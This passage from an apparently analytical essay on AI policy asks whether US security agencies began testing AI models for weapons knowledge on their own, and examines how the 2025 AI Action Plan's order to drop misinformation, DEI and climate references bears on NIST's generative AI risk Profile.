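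Britain also fits the argument poorly. Its institute grew out of a government taskforce with many links to the safety community, and Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Premise 4 implies that the institute should have started with one of the narrowest agendas, but it started with the broadest of the four examined here.

### Whether security agencies began on their own

If national security staff would have tested AI models for weapons knowledge without the safety community's recruits, those recruits mattered less than they seem to. The Department of Energy is the natural place to check, because its laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

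The same order gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop a plan for tools that could detect whether an AI model's output posed a nuclear, biological, chemical or other threat, and to begin carrying it out. This instruction was more explicit about weapons than anything the order asked of NIST. The White House also gave Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop such weapons. It told the Defense Department to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

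So the president expected career security staff to do much of this work, which is evidence against the idea that testing for weapons depended on a few people at the Commerce Department. It does not show that the Energy Department would have started on its own. The order directed the department to use "existing solutions where possible", which implies that something useful already existed, but a tool for tracking nuclear materials, for example, doesn't test a language model.

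The agencies now coordinate their tests through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members include the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the military, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. NIST says the institute established and leads the taskforce. If so, the security agencies had the weapons experts and the institute brought the agencies together, which gives the argument about staff some support. But NIST is describing its own importance, and the slides don't show who proposed the taskforce.

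More recently, the security agencies gained a programme of their own. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified process to decide which models have cyber capabilities serious enough to need early review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the process. The service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. This work, too, began with a president's instruction rather than on career staff's own initiative.

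Security staff were willing and well qualified, but there is no clear public evidence that they acted first. This is weak evidence for either side. Only seven months passed between the release of GPT-4 and Biden's order, so agencies had very little time to begin before they were told to. Security agencies also keep secrets, so if an Energy Department laboratory had tested a language model for nuclear knowledge in the summer of 2023, the public might still not know.

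### The instruction to remove three subjects

According to the staffing argument, career scientists produce a broad list like the Profile's when nobody from the safety community interferes. Events since July 2025 suggest that the list's publication also depended on the government's willingness to publish it.

On 23 July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 policies. According to NIST's March 2026 presentation, more than 25 of the plan's actions name the agency, including an instruction to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

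NIST has not yet published the revised framework. A notice above the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) repeats the instruction and says a revision is in progress. The 2023 text was still online in August 2026, more than a year after the plan came out. Meanwhile, NIST has worked on other projects, including an April 2026 concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

The instruction mentions the framework but not the Profile. NIST still listed the Profile on its framework page in June 2026, with no warning that it was out of date. But all the Profile's suggested actions come under the framework's subcategories. If NIST removes or rewrites some of those subcategories, it will have to revise the Profile too, or the two documents will no longer match.

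Three of the twelve risks correspond to the subjects on the White House's list: Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts. Together they account for 134 of the 430 risk tags in the Profile's tables, or 31%.

The match is loose, so NIST might not have to remove much. Diversity, equity and inclusion usually refers to hiring and workplace policies, so the framework's category on workforce diversity is an obvious target. But NIST could probably keep a rule against unequal error rates in medical software under the heading of accuracy. The consortium has a task group on bias, so the word "bias" still seems to be acceptable.

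The administration objected to some uses of information integrity, but parts of it have also survived under other names. The Action Plan called for NIST to consider turning its work on detecting deepfakes into a formal guideline, and NIST planned to release a first set of tools and data for forensic examiners in September 2026. The plan also called for tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's "talking points". These are tests for disinformation, although the administration would not call them that.

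The instruction had nothing to do with who worked at NIST. The Information Technology Laboratory, where the Profile was written, is still responsible for the framework, and in March 2026 it still employed several of the people who had worked on the Profile or its tests. If they had written their first generative AI profile in 2026, they could hardly have given misinformation and carbon emissions their own headings. An order issued under Biden, which condemned discrimination and disinformation in its opening sentences, had permitted them to do so.
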